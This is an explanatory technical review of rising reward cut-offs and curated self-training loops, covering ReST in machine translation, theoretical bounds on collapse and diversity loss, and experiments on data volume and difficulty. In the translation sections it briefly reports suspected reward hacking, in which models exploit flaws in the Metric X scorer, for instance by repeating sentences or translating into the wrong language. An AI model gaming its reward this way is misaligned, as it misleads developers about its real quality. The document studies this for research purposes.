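The last three rows also describe the model after each step of the three-step example, if it trains on the final selection too. Each step needs 10,000 draws and adds 2.30 to the divergence, but the gains shrink from 1.75 to 0.91 and then 0.70 standard deviations. The first cut causes most of the loss in variance.

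The table gives the variance of the scores, which does not measure how varied the outputs are. A model could write a thousand different outputs that all score 0.95, or the same one every time. Truncation preserves the relative probabilities of individual survivors, but it can still change the balance between types of output. Suppose a model uses method A for half of its solutions and method B for the rest. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1, but B's average is 0.5 lower. With a cut-off at A's mean, B supplies 38% of the survivors. Its share falls to 21% if the cut-off is two standard deviations above A's mean, and to 15% if it is three. A rising cut-off on a graded reward can therefore reduce variety even when training is perfect, whereas a verifier that accepts both methods at the same rate leaves their shares unchanged.

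### Selection that compounds

Selection can also favour better outputs without a cut-off, and the effect builds up over rounds. *SIFR* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training image generators, analyses a model that is refitted exactly in each round to its own outputs, weighted by reward. After k rounds, an output's original probability has been multiplied by R(y)^k, up to a constant factor. The ratio of the probability of an output with a reward of 0.9 to that of one with a reward of 0.6 therefore grows by a factor of 1.5 per round, or about 58 over ten rounds. Under a fixed cut-off of 0.5, this ratio would not change.

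Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model people who choose their favourites, as users of image generators do when they pick one of four pictures to enlarge. In each round the model produces K candidates, and a person picks candidate y with a probability proportional to e^{r(y)}, where r is the person's reward. The next model trains only on the picks. As K grows, the update approaches

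$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\,\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

After t rounds, the original probability of each output y has been multiplied by e^{t r(y)} and rescaled. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would give the same result with a KL penalty of weight 1/t, so each further round is equivalent to weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model.

For finite K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that

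$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where r_* is the highest reward that the original model can reach. The average must keep rising as long as outputs differ in reward. But it cannot exceed e^{r_*}, so the variance has to shrink to zero. If the original model gives the best outputs some positive probability, the limit is the original model restricted to those outputs. A hard filter with a cut-off just below the maximum would produce exactly the same distribution. Mild selection, repeated for long enough, thus ends where the strictest cut-off would. The cross-entropy method has a similar endpoint. In the description given by *CEoptim* (2015), the levels approach the optimal value while the fitted distribution shrinks to a single point.

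The proof requires rewards to have a maximum. If rewards were normally distributed with variance σ², and so had no upper limit, the large-K update would raise the mean by σ² in every round and leave the variance unchanged.

Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 selected from them. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model produced almost nothing but aeroplanes within ten rounds. They then used the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose as the reward. This reward favoured no class explicitly, but the class shares still drifted apart, presumably because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

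Mixing in real images prevented the drift. When two-thirds of the data in each round was real, the class shares stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Unlike the human translations in ReST's pool, the real images were not filtered.

### Raters who disagree

Real raters disagree, which might keep the model from converging on a narrow set of outputs. Two later papers model this disagreement differently and so reach different conclusions about whether it does.

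Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, treat each judgement as a shared reward plus an individual deviation. The deviations average out, and a model trained only on its own selected outputs still converges to those with the highest average appeal. This result is very sensitive to small errors in the reward. If two outputs have rewards of 0.90 and 0.89, the model ends up producing only the first, but if the second is overrated by 0.02, it ends up producing only the second. By the same reasoning, a cut-off that rose to the maximum reward would be just as sensitive.

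Real data again makes the loop more stable, but the guarantees in both papers require the share of real data to exceed (K − 1)/K, which is 75% when people choose among four candidates. At 80%, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the real data stays below 1.39. Zhao and colleagues show that, with the same mixture, a reward error of at most 0.1 changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most 10 percentage points, however long training continues. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the process converges with finite K and less real data.

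Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, consider groups with consistently different tastes. Each choice follows reward r₁ with probability q and reward r₂ otherwise. For large K, the update is

$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\left(q\,\frac{e^{r_1(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]}\right)$$

The denominators prevent collapse. If the outputs that the first group likes become rare, the average of e^{r₁} falls, so each choice by that group boosts those outputs more strongly. Adding the two rewards into a single score would remove this correction and restore convergence to the best-scoring outputs.

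The proof assumes that the two groups' favourites do not overlap and that all other outputs lose probability in every round. The first group's favourites then end up with a share close to q, and the share is guaranteed to be closer when each group dislikes the other's favourites more. With q = 0.5 and a reward gap of 3 (after a small allowance for near-best outputs), the share must lie between 47% and 53%. With a gap of 1, it can be anywhere from 21% to 79%. When the gap is very large, the result matches a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory that maximises the product of the parties' gains, each raised to the power of that party's weight. This adds little evidence of fairness, because the weights are simply q and 1 − q.

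Falahati and colleagues ran CIFAR-10 experiments in which each preference favoured one class. They measured the entropy of the class shares, which is 2.30 when all ten classes are equally common. The entropy was 0.03 with one preference, 1.10 with two equally frequent preferences and 1.69 with five. Image quality also improved as they added preferences.

When preferences were unequal, diversity was much lower than the theory for large K suggests. With q = 0.3, the entropy was only 0.04, close to complete collapse, whereas final shares of 30% and 70% would give 0.61. The small number of candidates in each choice may explain this. One choice among K candidates can raise an output's probability at most K-fold, so a group that makes a share q of the choices can bring its favourites back from near-zero probability only if qK is greater than 1. No minority meets that condition when people choose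 between two candidates.

Falahati and colleagues also retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using two rewards that favored different output lengths. Its texts stayed more varied in length when the two target lengths were further apart. Because both rewards depended only on word count, the experiment does not show whether the content also stayed varied.

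## Mathematical analysis with limited samples

Raising the cut-off leaves fewer examples to train on. A model fitted to few examples reproduces the filtered distribution poorly, so some of its outputs fall below the cut-off and some kinds of good output disappear. Beyond a certain point, the harm from this error outweighs the benefit of better examples.

### A guarantee for one round

Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound that contains both effects. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new model's expected reward satisfies

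$$V_{\text{new}} \;\ge\; \tau\left(1 - \frac{Z}{\alpha_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n_t}}\right)$$

The terms are as follows:

- τ is the cut-off, and so the lowest reward that an accepted output can have.
- n_t is the number of accepted examples in round t.
- |Π| is the number of candidate models that training chooses among. The more candidates there are, the more data it takes to rule out the wrong ones.
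- Z is the mean acceptance rate over all prompts, and α_min is the acceptance rate of the worst prompt.

The square root is an upper bound on how often the new model writes an output below the cut-off, averaged over prompts as they occur in the training set. Hard prompts are rarer in the training set than in actual use, so the error on them may be larger, and the factor Z/α_min accounts for this. The bound is then calculated with a reward of τ for every output above the cut-off and zero for every other output.

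Raising τ increases the first factor and reduces n_t. To see where the balance lies, suppose that rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, that all prompts have the same acceptance rate, and that 2·log(|Π|/δ) = 40. The acceptance rate is then 1 − τ and Z/α_min is 1. The bound takes these values:

| Cut-off τ | Share accepted | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
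| 0.5 | 50% | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The best of the four cut-offs is 0.9 with 10,000 samples, 0.95 with 100,000 and 0.99 with a million. If any cut-off is allowed, the best values are about 0.89, 0.95 and 0.98, which keep roughly 1,100, 4,800 and 22,000 examples. With each tenfold increase in sampling, the best cut-off keeps about half the share of samples but produces a training set more than four times as large.

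These figures are guaranteed lower bounds, so the actual average reward may be higher. At τ = 0.5, exact fitting would give an average reward of 0.75, but the bound can never exceed 0.5, the average before training. The best cut-off also depends on how rewards are counted in the proof. If accepted outputs are credited with their true average instead of τ, which the same argument allows, the best cut-off for 10,000 samples drops from 0.89 to 0.84.

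The value of 40 is also generous, because with δ = 5% it corresponds to about 24 million candidate models. If we counted every possible setting of 7 billion 16-bit weights as a candidate, the bound would stay below zero until the developer had about 155 billion accepted examples. Liu and colleagues argue that the effective number of candidates is much smaller, citing evidence that fine-tuning a strong model involves relatively few degrees of freedom.

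The theorem also assumes that one of the candidates matches the filtered distribution exactly, that training finds the candidate that best fits the data, and that every prompt has some chance of producing an accepted output. The direction of the trade-off is more believable than any particular optimum.

### Better models supply more data

To study repeated rounds, Liu and colleagues restrict rewards to 0 and 1. The average reward then equals the acceptance rate, so a model that tries each of n questions once and solves 40% of them supplies about 0.4n training examples. In the paper's feedback loop, a better model supplies more examples, so the next model can fit the filtered distribution more closely.

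If we leave out two small corrections, a model with average reward x guarantees its successor a reward of at least

$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{x}}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{c}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here c describes how uneven the questions' acceptance rates are. The assumption is that all but a small share γ of questions have an acceptance rate at least c times the average. That exception is one of the omitted corrections, and it keeps the full guarantee below 1 − γ.

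With c = 0.5, 2,000 questions per round and the same value of 40 as before, the guarantee rises from 0.30 to 0.48, 0.59, 0.63 and 0.64 over the next four rounds, then levels off at 0.65. It levels off because n questions can supply at most n examples, however good the model becomes. A model that starts below 0.10 has too few accepted examples for the guarantee to rise. With 10,000 questions per round, the guarantee rises from any starting point between about 0.02 and 0.86.

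Experiments by Liu and colleagues broadly follow this pattern. They ran three rounds on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with Qwen3-8B, which began at 27.5% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 23.5% with 600 questions per round and rose to 30.7% with 2,400. Allowing up to 16 attempts per question raised final accuracy to 32.9%. A much weaker model, which started at 3.0%, ended slightly lower. On an easier set of problems, a strong model fell from 97.9% to 96.7%. All these runs used right-or-wrong rewards, so they test the effect of sample size and task difficulty but not of the cut-off.

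### Whether the loop justifies a higher cut-off

The cut-off has no role in the feedback loop, because the rewards there only mark outputs as right or wrong. With graded rewards, more of a better model's outputs pass the cut-off, so a developer can either keep it and train on more examples or raise it and train on better ones.

The bound for a single round lets us compare these options. In the example with uniform rewards, a cut-off of 0.89 and 10,000 samples give a guarantee of 0.72. Suppose training improves the model so that its rewards are now uniform between 0.5 and 1, and the developer draws another 10,000 samples:

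| Choice in the second round | Cut-off | Accepted examples | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old cut-off | 0.89 | 2,200 | 0.770 |
| Use the best cut-off | 0.92 | 1,600 | 0.775 |
| Keep the old share, 11% | 0.945 | 1,100 | 0.765 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from sampling from a better model. Raising the cut-off to 0.92 adds about 0.005, and a top-fraction rule raises the cut-off too far. In this example, the best schedule raises it slowly enough for the training set to keep growing.

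Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Spend Wisely*, study how to divide a fixed budget of accepted examples among rounds, and also conclude that the training set should grow. In their simplest case, the model produces numbers from a normal distribution whose mean it has to learn. The reward is highest at zero, and each number enters the training set with a probability equal to its reward. If the reward curve is as wide as the distribution, each round of selection halves both the distance between the mean and zero and any error left over from earlier rounds. Errors in the last rounds therefore matter most, and the best plan doubles the number of examples every round. A budget of 3,100 examples over five rounds would be split into 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. The variance of the final error is then 44% lower than with 620 examples in every round.

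For a broader class of models, Yang and colleagues prove that training on the same number of examples, n₀, in every round leaves the reward short of its maximum by an amount proportional to 1/√n₀, with probability at least one quarter, no matter how many rounds follow. Increasing the number of examples over the rounds avoids this limit, and it also gave better results in experiments on image denoising and mathematical reasoning. A developer who draws the same number of outputs each round and keeps the best 10% is training on a constant number of examples. The theorem assumes an acceptance rule that never changes, so it does not show whether that developer would do better by raising the cut-off more slowly, but it does identify a drawback of keeping the training set the same size as the cut-off rises.

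More data cannot fully replace selection. In an experiment in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on 10 million unfiltered synthetic examples did worse than the model that generated them, despite having 50 times as much training data.

In some cases, strictness affects only how fast the model learns. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study linear regression, in which the model fits a weighted sum of its inputs. A verifier accepts a synthetic data point if it lies close enough to the verifier's own prediction. Over many rounds, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, provided the number of accepted points keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the estimate the model reaches. By the same reasoning, gradually tightening the filter would lead to the same estimate. Sheen and Zhou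 (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, likewise find that a sufficiently tight threshold shrinks the starting model's contribution to the error at a geometric rate.

Both analyses concern estimating the right values, whereas a reward cut-off in language-model training defines what counts as good enough. Yi and colleagues also fix the number of points that survive the filter, so the drawback of a stricter filter in their theory is the extra sampling needed to reach that number. Their result still helps explain why repeated rounds with an unchanged filter can be useful, as in Chaudhry's experiment. Even with unlimited data and a perfect verifier, their model doesn't reach the right answer in one round, because a linear model with ordinary noise cannot reproduce the filtered distribution exactly.

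When rewards are only right or wrong, harder questions can replace a higher cut-off. Liu and colleagues compared three rounds of training on an even mixture of easy, medium and hard questions with schedules that moved towards harder ones. In nine of ten types of mathematics problem, the best schedule kept some questions of every difficulty in every round. For one type, finding the nearest integer root, a partial shift scored 2.5 points higher than the even mixture, while a complete move from easy to medium to hard scored 6.6 points lower.

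### Approaches lost by chance

A small training set can lose an approach that is as good as the others. Suppose 5% of the acceptable outputs to a prompt use a particular method. The chance that none of k accepted outputs uses it is 0.95^k, or about 60% when k is 10. If the method is missing from the sample and the new model copies the sample's frequencies exactly, the model never uses that method on that prompt again.

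We can measure variety by H, the probability that two outputs to the same prompt use different approaches:

$$H = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

where p_i is the share of approach i. After exact refitting on k outputs, two new outputs are copies of the same training example with probability 1/k, in which case they cannot differ. Otherwise they differ with the old probability H. Each round therefore multiplies expected variety by 1 − 1/k.

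| Accepted outputs per prompt | Chance that a 5% approach is absent | Expected variety left after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 13% |
| 10 | 60% | 59% |
| 30 | 21% | 84% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% |

Variety falls most in the rounds that keep the fewest outputs. If a developer keeps 15 outputs per prompt in each of three rounds, 81% of the variety remains on average. If a rising cut-off leaves 30, then 10, then 5, the total is still 45, but only 70% of the variety remains on average.

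Biologists call this process genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a small population. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, derives the same rule for N individuals with two copies of each gene: the population loses a fraction 1/(2N) of its variety per generation. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) illustrates the process by simulating models that are repeatedly refitted to 100 of their own samples. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applies the biological theory to generations of AI models and tests how closely real networks follow it. Two kinds of sequence-generating network lost variety more slowly than the formula predicts, because they gave some probability to items absent from their training data. An image generator lost variety faster, going from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen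 generations.

A language model also uses the same weights for every prompt, so if a method disappears from one prompt's accepted outputs but remains in another's, the model may carry it over. The table therefore probably overstates the loss of methods that work on many prompts, and is more realistic for those that suit only one. Chance losses are also hard to see in totals. When each prompt has ten accepted outputs, the 5% method is missing from 60% of prompts but averages 12.5% of the outputs in the rest, so its overall share is still 5%.

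Adding real data limits the loss of variety. In Gilestro's model, the loss depends on the number of real samples added each round and hardly at all on the number of synthetic ones. One real sample per round preserves two-thirds of the original variety in the long run, and ten preserve 95%. The guarantees of Ferbach and Zhao and their colleagues require most of the data to be real, but their models include a reward that pushes in the same direction every round, whereas the losses in Gilestro's model are random. A few real samples can repeatedly restore what chance removes, but they have much less effect against steady selection.

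Preserving rare approaches takes far more real samples than preserving average variety. A round needs about 10,000 real samples to have a 63% chance of including an item that occurs, on average, once in every 10,000. ReST's rising cut-off weakens the protection that real samples provide, since it also filters the human translations.

### The shift towards easy prompts

When all prompts share one reward cut-off, most of the training data comes from easy prompts. With limited data, the model therefore learns least about the prompts with the fewest samples that pass the cut-off.

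The two-prompt example from earlier shows how large the penalty can be. Suppose that half of 10,000 questions behave like the easy prompt and half like the hard one, and take the sample shares as true acceptance rates. The developer either makes one attempt per question or makes up to ten and keeps the first output that passes. With 2·log(|Π|/δ) = 40 again, the bound gives:

| Cut-off | Attempts per question | Z/α_min | Accepted examples | Guarantee |
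|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.83 | 5,500 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 3.50 | 3,500 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | Up to 10 | 1.01 | 9,900 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | Up to 10 | 1.27 | 8,300 | 0.73 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers the guarantee with one attempt per question but raises it with up to ten attempts, because the hard questions then supply nearly as many examples as the easy ones. With up to ten attempts, the 0.8 cut-off takes about 41,000 samples in all, compared with 22,000 for 0.7. At 0.9, no number of attempts helps, because the acceptance rate for the hard questions in this example is zero.

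In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same imbalance in MetaMathQA, a widely used set of synthetic mathematics solutions. Its creators had sampled the same number of solutions for each question and kept the correct ones. The hardest of five difficulty levels had the most original questions but supplied only 10.5% of the solutions, and 51.1% of its questions had none.

To correct the imbalance, Tong and colleagues set quotas. One version aimed for 40 correct solutions to every question, and the other aimed for more on harder questions, up to 192. Each produced about 590,000 examples. They capped the number of attempts per question, since some questions might never fill their quota. The equal version took around 5 million samples to fill over 90% of its quotas, or about eight for every example kept. The version that favoured hard questions needed over 15 million to reach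 90%. The final datasets, with over 95% of quotas filled, took about 150 million samples and 160 days of computing on one A100 graphics processor, so most of the sampling went into the last few percentage points.

With the same number of examples, Llama3-8B averaged 35.2% on six mathematics benchmarks under ordinary filtering, 38.7% under the equal quota, and 39.7% under the version favouring hard questions. Two models that were already stronger at mathematics gained about one point or less. In a separate test, Tong and colleagues guaranteed every question at least one solution, which helped with easy questions when the dataset was small but made little difference on hard ones. Keeping only the best output for each prompt may therefore preserve coverage without teaching the model much about difficult prompts.

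*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer samples. It gives every problem two attempts, then ten more if it is still unsolved, and a hundred more if those also fail. A problem that the model solves half of the time is usually finished after two attempts. One that it solves 1% of the time usually uses all 112 and still has a 32% chance of remaining unsolved. If outputs are accepted for passing a reward cut-off instead of for being correct, each accepted output takes an average of 1/α samples, where α is the acceptance rate. A cut-off that reduces a prompt's acceptance rate from 10% to 2% therefore means that filling its quota takes five times as many samples.

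The imbalance can grow over rounds even if the filter stays the same. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, report that solutions to difficult questions almost disappear as training continues. With one or two attempts per question, three of their four models ended up worse than after fine-tuning on the original human solutions. More attempts helped, but progress stopped after the third round. Results improved when they added an existing correct solution for each question the model had failed to solve. This suggests that the missing questions mattered, although the added solutions also contained information that filtering could not have supplied.

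Hard examples may be most valuable when a rising cut-off removes them. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) analyses a simple classifier trained on selected examples. Its simulations paired a strong or weak data-generating model with plentiful or scarce data. Keeping only a small set of hard examples worked best when the generator was strong and data was plentiful, while keeping everything worked best in the other three cases. The result supports stricter selection later in training, when the model is better, but only if the developer selects for difficulty, and a shared reward cut-off favours easy examples.

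Dohmatob and colleagues see the same pattern in published results for a 32-billion-parameter language model on AIME, a mathematics competition. Training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples gave 56.7% accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the full pool of 59,000 they were chosen from. On the hardest questions, however, accuracy rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. Those two training sets came from different sources, so size may not explain the whole difference.

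## Experiments with rising cut-offs in machine translation

Early, looser cut-offs on a fixed pool can affect the final model only because training is inexact, and only experiments can show whether they help. Gulcehre and colleagues ran the first ones in 2023, when they introduced ReST and tested it on machine translation. The average reward rose at every stage on all three of their datasets, but they did not test whether a single strict cut-off would have done as well with the same amount of training.

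### Three translation tasks

Gulcehre and colleagues chose translation because it had established reward models and standard tests. Their reward model, Metric X, scores a translation against the source sentence, without using a human translation. This lets it rate a model's translation above the human one, but also makes it easier for a model to exploit.

They first trained each translation model on human translations, which gave them a supervised baseline, and then sampled a pool from it. The German–English model was a "tiny" version of the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. The pools differed greatly in size and shape:

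| Task | Candidates per sentence | Pool size | Source sentences (approx.) | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English (IWSLT 2014) | 100 | 16 million | 160,000 | 5 |
| Chinese–English (WMT 2020) | 25 | 890 million | 36 million | 4 |
| English–Chinese (internal web data) | 1,000 | 3 million | 3,000 | 2 |

The source-sentence counts come from dividing the pool size by the number of candidates per sentence. To save computation, the team ran ReST for English–Chinese only on a small fine-tuning set, which is why that pool covered so few sentences. The model had already trained on a much larger dataset.

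They sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which they found often gave a broad range of rewards. A rising cut-off needs that range, because there is little to select between when all the candidates for a sentence score about the same. They took the cut-offs from the hand-set list described earlier, which rises to 0.99.

### Reward by stage and round

The German–English results are the most detailed. Rewards here are on a scale from 0 to 100, so a cut-off of 0.9 corresponds to 90.

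| Training | Mean reward | Distinct samples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on human translations | 70.9 | none from the model |
| One round, unfiltered pool | 71.9 | 16 million |
| One round, four stages | 77.8 | 16 million |
| Second round, three stages | 83.1 | 32 million |
| Online reinforcement learning | 71.6 | 24 million |

Training on the whole pool added only 1.0 point. Even this small gain needs an explanation, because a model that reproduced its own outputs exactly would have the same average as before. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 makes a model write its more probable translations more often, and training on them may make that preference permanent. The extra training on a mixture of sampled and human translations may also have helped. The gain was much larger once the developers filtered the model's translations, with the four filtered stages adding another 5.9 points.

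The first cut-off, 0.7, was almost the same as the supervised model's average reward, so the first stage was a mild filter. The last cut-off for the four-stage model that scored 77.8 is less certain. It was 0.95 if that model is the five-stage run before its final stage, or 0.99 if it came from a separate four-stage run. The first reading is more likely, because the one-stage model for Chinese–English used a cut-off of 0.8, the lowest value in the four-stage list. Gulcehre and colleagues do not report how many translations passed each cut-off, so the gains cannot be related to the share of the pool that the filter kept.

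The second round raised the reward by another 5.3 points on German–English but by only 0.8 on English–Chinese. The number of candidates may explain part of this difference. The first English–Chinese pool had 1,000 candidates per sentence, so it probably already contained excellent translations of most sentences, which left less for a new pool to add. The first German–English pool had only 100 per sentence, so new samples from a better model could supply translations that it lacked. This is only a guess, because the two tasks also differ in language, model size and number of stages.

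Rewards on separate test sets followed the same trends. When Gulcehre and colleagues replaced the supervised loss function with GOLD, an offline reinforcement learning method (one that learns from stored data), rewards on Chinese–English still rose with more stages, although plain supervised training did better at every stage. Several other offline reinforcement learning methods gave no notable improvement over the supervised baseline.

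### Stricter filters or more training

Each new stage tightened the filter, shrank the training set, lowered the learning rate and added to the total training time, all at the same time. At 500,000 steps per stage, four stages could total up to 2 million steps, whereas training on the unfiltered pool presumably took only 500,000.

Keeping the best-scoring version of the model from each stage also biases the results towards improvement. If the choice includes the model that entered the stage, the selected reward cannot fall, whatever effect the new cut-off has. This cannot explain gains as large as 5.9 points, but it makes a steady rise from stage to stage less informative.

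Here is what each comparison on German–English changes:

| Comparison | Gain | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised to unfiltered pool | 1.0 | Model's own translations added; more training |
| Unfiltered pool to four stages | 5.9 | Filtering; rising cut-off; lower learning rates; up to 1.5 million more steps |
| Four stages to second round | 5.3 | New pool; second series of cut-offs; up to 1.5 million more steps |

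To measure the effect of raising the cut-off, a developer would compare the model that went through all four cut-offs with one trained only at the final cut-off, for the full 2 million steps and with the same reductions in learning rate. A third model, trained for as many steps at a cut-off of 0.7, would show how much of the gain came from the extra steps. Gulcehre and colleagues describe neither of these runs.

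Two of their additional German–English tests provide evidence about the effect of stricter cut-offs. The first used the percentile rule, which sets a separate cut-off for each sentence. Higher percentiles gave higher rewards, but the gains became small above the 90th. With 100 candidates per sentence, the 90th percentile keeps about 10 translations of each sentence, or 1.6 million in all, and the 99th keeps one, or 160,000 in all.

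If the model fitted the filtered data exactly and scores were normally distributed, moving from the best 10% to the best 1% would raise the average score by another 0.9 standard deviations, about half the gain from the first cut. Two plausible reasons could explain why the gains levelled off sooner. Scores have a maximum of 1, so the best few translations of a sentence may score almost the same. The smaller training set may also have lowered the reward about as much as the better examples raised it, especially since a fixed number of training steps repeats each example ten times as often when the set is a tenth of the size. Gulcehre and colleagues do not report a fall in reward at high percentiles, so this test shows diminishing returns but no clear over-filtering.

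The second test used the interpolation rule, in which a higher γ moves the cut-off closer to each sentence's best score. The most useful result on the question comes from the single-stage runs, where raising γ helped substantially. These models never passed through a series of cut-offs, so a stricter cut-off alone can produce a large gain.

Further runs used several stages and a different starting value of γ. Gulcehre and colleagues concluded that the number of stages and the choice of thresholds both had a large effect on the final model. But the caption gives 0.5 as both the old and the new starting value, presumably a misprint, and the paper does not describe matching total training time across runs. The right comparison would have been with a single-stage run that had the same final γ and total training time as the multi-stage run.

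### Best-of-N sampling and variety

Gulcehre and colleagues did not measure the variety of translations directly. Their closest test was of best-of-N sampling, where drawing more samples would bring no improvement if a model wrote the same translation every time.

All the ReST models improved as N increased, by about as much as the supervised model did. The best ReST model needed fewer than 10 samples to match the supervised model with 200. This could be due to a higher average reward, a wider spread of rewards, or both. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 200 samples is on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10 is 1.5 above it. A model with the same spread as the supervised model could therefore match it with 10 samples if its average reward were 1.2 of the supervised model's standard deviations higher. With half the spread, its average would have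 to be 2.0 higher.

The ReST models gained about as much from extra samples as the supervised model did, so the spread of their rewards probably did not shrink much. This is weak evidence against a complete collapse in diversity. But it doesn't show much about variety in wording or sentence structure, because nearly identical translations can also receive different scores. A model could lose most of its alternative phrasings and still benefit from best-of-N.

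After three stages, a model with 200 samples per sentence reached a reward of 1, the highest possible, and scored above the human translations. Gulcehre and colleagues found flaws in their reward model, so this result is better evidence that best-of-N sampling scores well on Metric X than that the translations are flawless.

### Comparison with online reinforcement learning

Unlike ReST, online reinforcement learning samples from the current model throughout training. Gulcehre and colleagues compared ReST with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the most widely used online method for training language models on human preferences. On German–English, PPO reached a reward of 71.6, about the same as training on the unfiltered pool and far below the 77.8 from one round of ReST. The researchers describe the amounts of data as similar, although PPO used 24 million distinct samples and one round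 of ReST used 16 million.

PPO also lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures how closely translations match the wording of human ones, by nearly 8 points, while ReST left it unchanged. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest the drop may be a sign of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting errors in the scoring. But successful exploitation would normally produce a high reward, and PPO's reward was only 0.7 points above the supervised baseline. A poorly tuned run would explain both the lower BLEU score and the small gain in reward at least as well.

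The comparison is therefore better evidence about that PPO run than about online training in general. A later paper, *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports better results with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online method that compares several outputs for the same prompt. The model translated English into another language and back, and earned a reward for how closely the result matched the original English. Translation quality, measured by overlap with human translations on a separate test set, improved consistently for models with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The tasks and measures are too different to rank this method against ReST, but the result shows that online training can improve translation without the drop that occurred with PPO.

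### Human ratings

Gulcehre and colleagues used human raters to check whether a higher reward meant better translations. The raters saw a source sentence with two translations, one from the supervised model and one from a ReST model, and scored each translation from 0 to 6. Every version of ReST scored significantly higher than the supervised baseline, so the gains in reward did not come only from exploiting Metric X.

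The human ratings ranked the versions of ReST in a different order from the rewards. A second round raised rewards further, but one round was best by human judgement. On German–English, the second round accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 reward points gained over the supervised baseline, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have continued past the first round.

This result concerns the number of rounds, and a second round brings a new pool, another series of cut-offs and more training. Any of these could have widened the gap between reward and human judgement. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the reward model became less reliable as the translation model moved away from its starting point. This can happen with more stages as well as more rounds, but they do not say which number of stages human raters preferred.

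The researchers also found weaknesses in the reward model. Its scores varied widely for translations that people scored 3 or lower, perhaps because it had learned mostly from good translations. A poor translation can therefore get a high score by chance and pass a strict filter, and the translation model then trains on it. Some scores also rose when the researchers repeated a sentence, whatever the quality of the original translation. They had designed tests for such cases before training, and still called the reward model the most robust of its kind available.

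One version of ReST did well with human raters by limiting how far the model could move from the original, using a loss called B-VMPO that penalizes KL divergence between the two. Gulcehre and colleagues credit this penalty and a learned estimate of expected reward with preventing the model from overfitting to Metric X. They also propose updating the reward model between rounds with new human ratings of the latest translations, but they did not test this.

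Researchers still find similar problems with scores that do not use a human reference. *Mending the Holes* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter translation model, tested in 1,414 language directions. When the only reward was an estimate of translation quality, the model did worse than with either of two fuller rewards, mainly because it translated into the wrong language. Adding a reward for language alignment improved one measure of quality but worsened another, because the model tended to add material that was not in the source. Both measures reached their best values only when the researchers also rewarded word alignment between source and translation. Raising a cut-off on the original score would not have removed the wrong-language translations if the scorer rated them highly.

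### Later studies

No later study appears to have replicated ReST's rising cut-offs or compared them with a single strict cut-off using the same amount of training compute. Researchers have reused other parts of the method. Singh and colleagues, for example, used right-or-wrong rewards and trained only once on each pool, in what they called a simplified version of ReST.

Translation researchers have also improved models without rising cut-offs. According to the review of earlier work in *QE-EBM* (2024), He and colleagues improved two translation models in 2024 with RAFT, keeping only the best translation of each sentence. This is the strictest possible selection among translations of the same sentence, and they used it from the start. The same review reports that Ramos and colleagues used PPO in 2023 and found it important to filter the training data with the reward model. Neither result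 shows what rising cut-offs would have added.

Repeated rounds have had mixed results. *Better, Faster* (2026) tested STaR and the simplified version of ReST on medical exam questions, running each for five rounds on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. With both methods, accuracy rose at first and then fell. The researchers suggest that the model overfitted to easy examples. A method that collected more difficult ones kept improving through all five rounds, though by less each time. A second round of ReST also did not help in the human ratings of translations, but the cause may be different, because medical questions have known answers and the translation problem seems to have come from an unreliable reward model.

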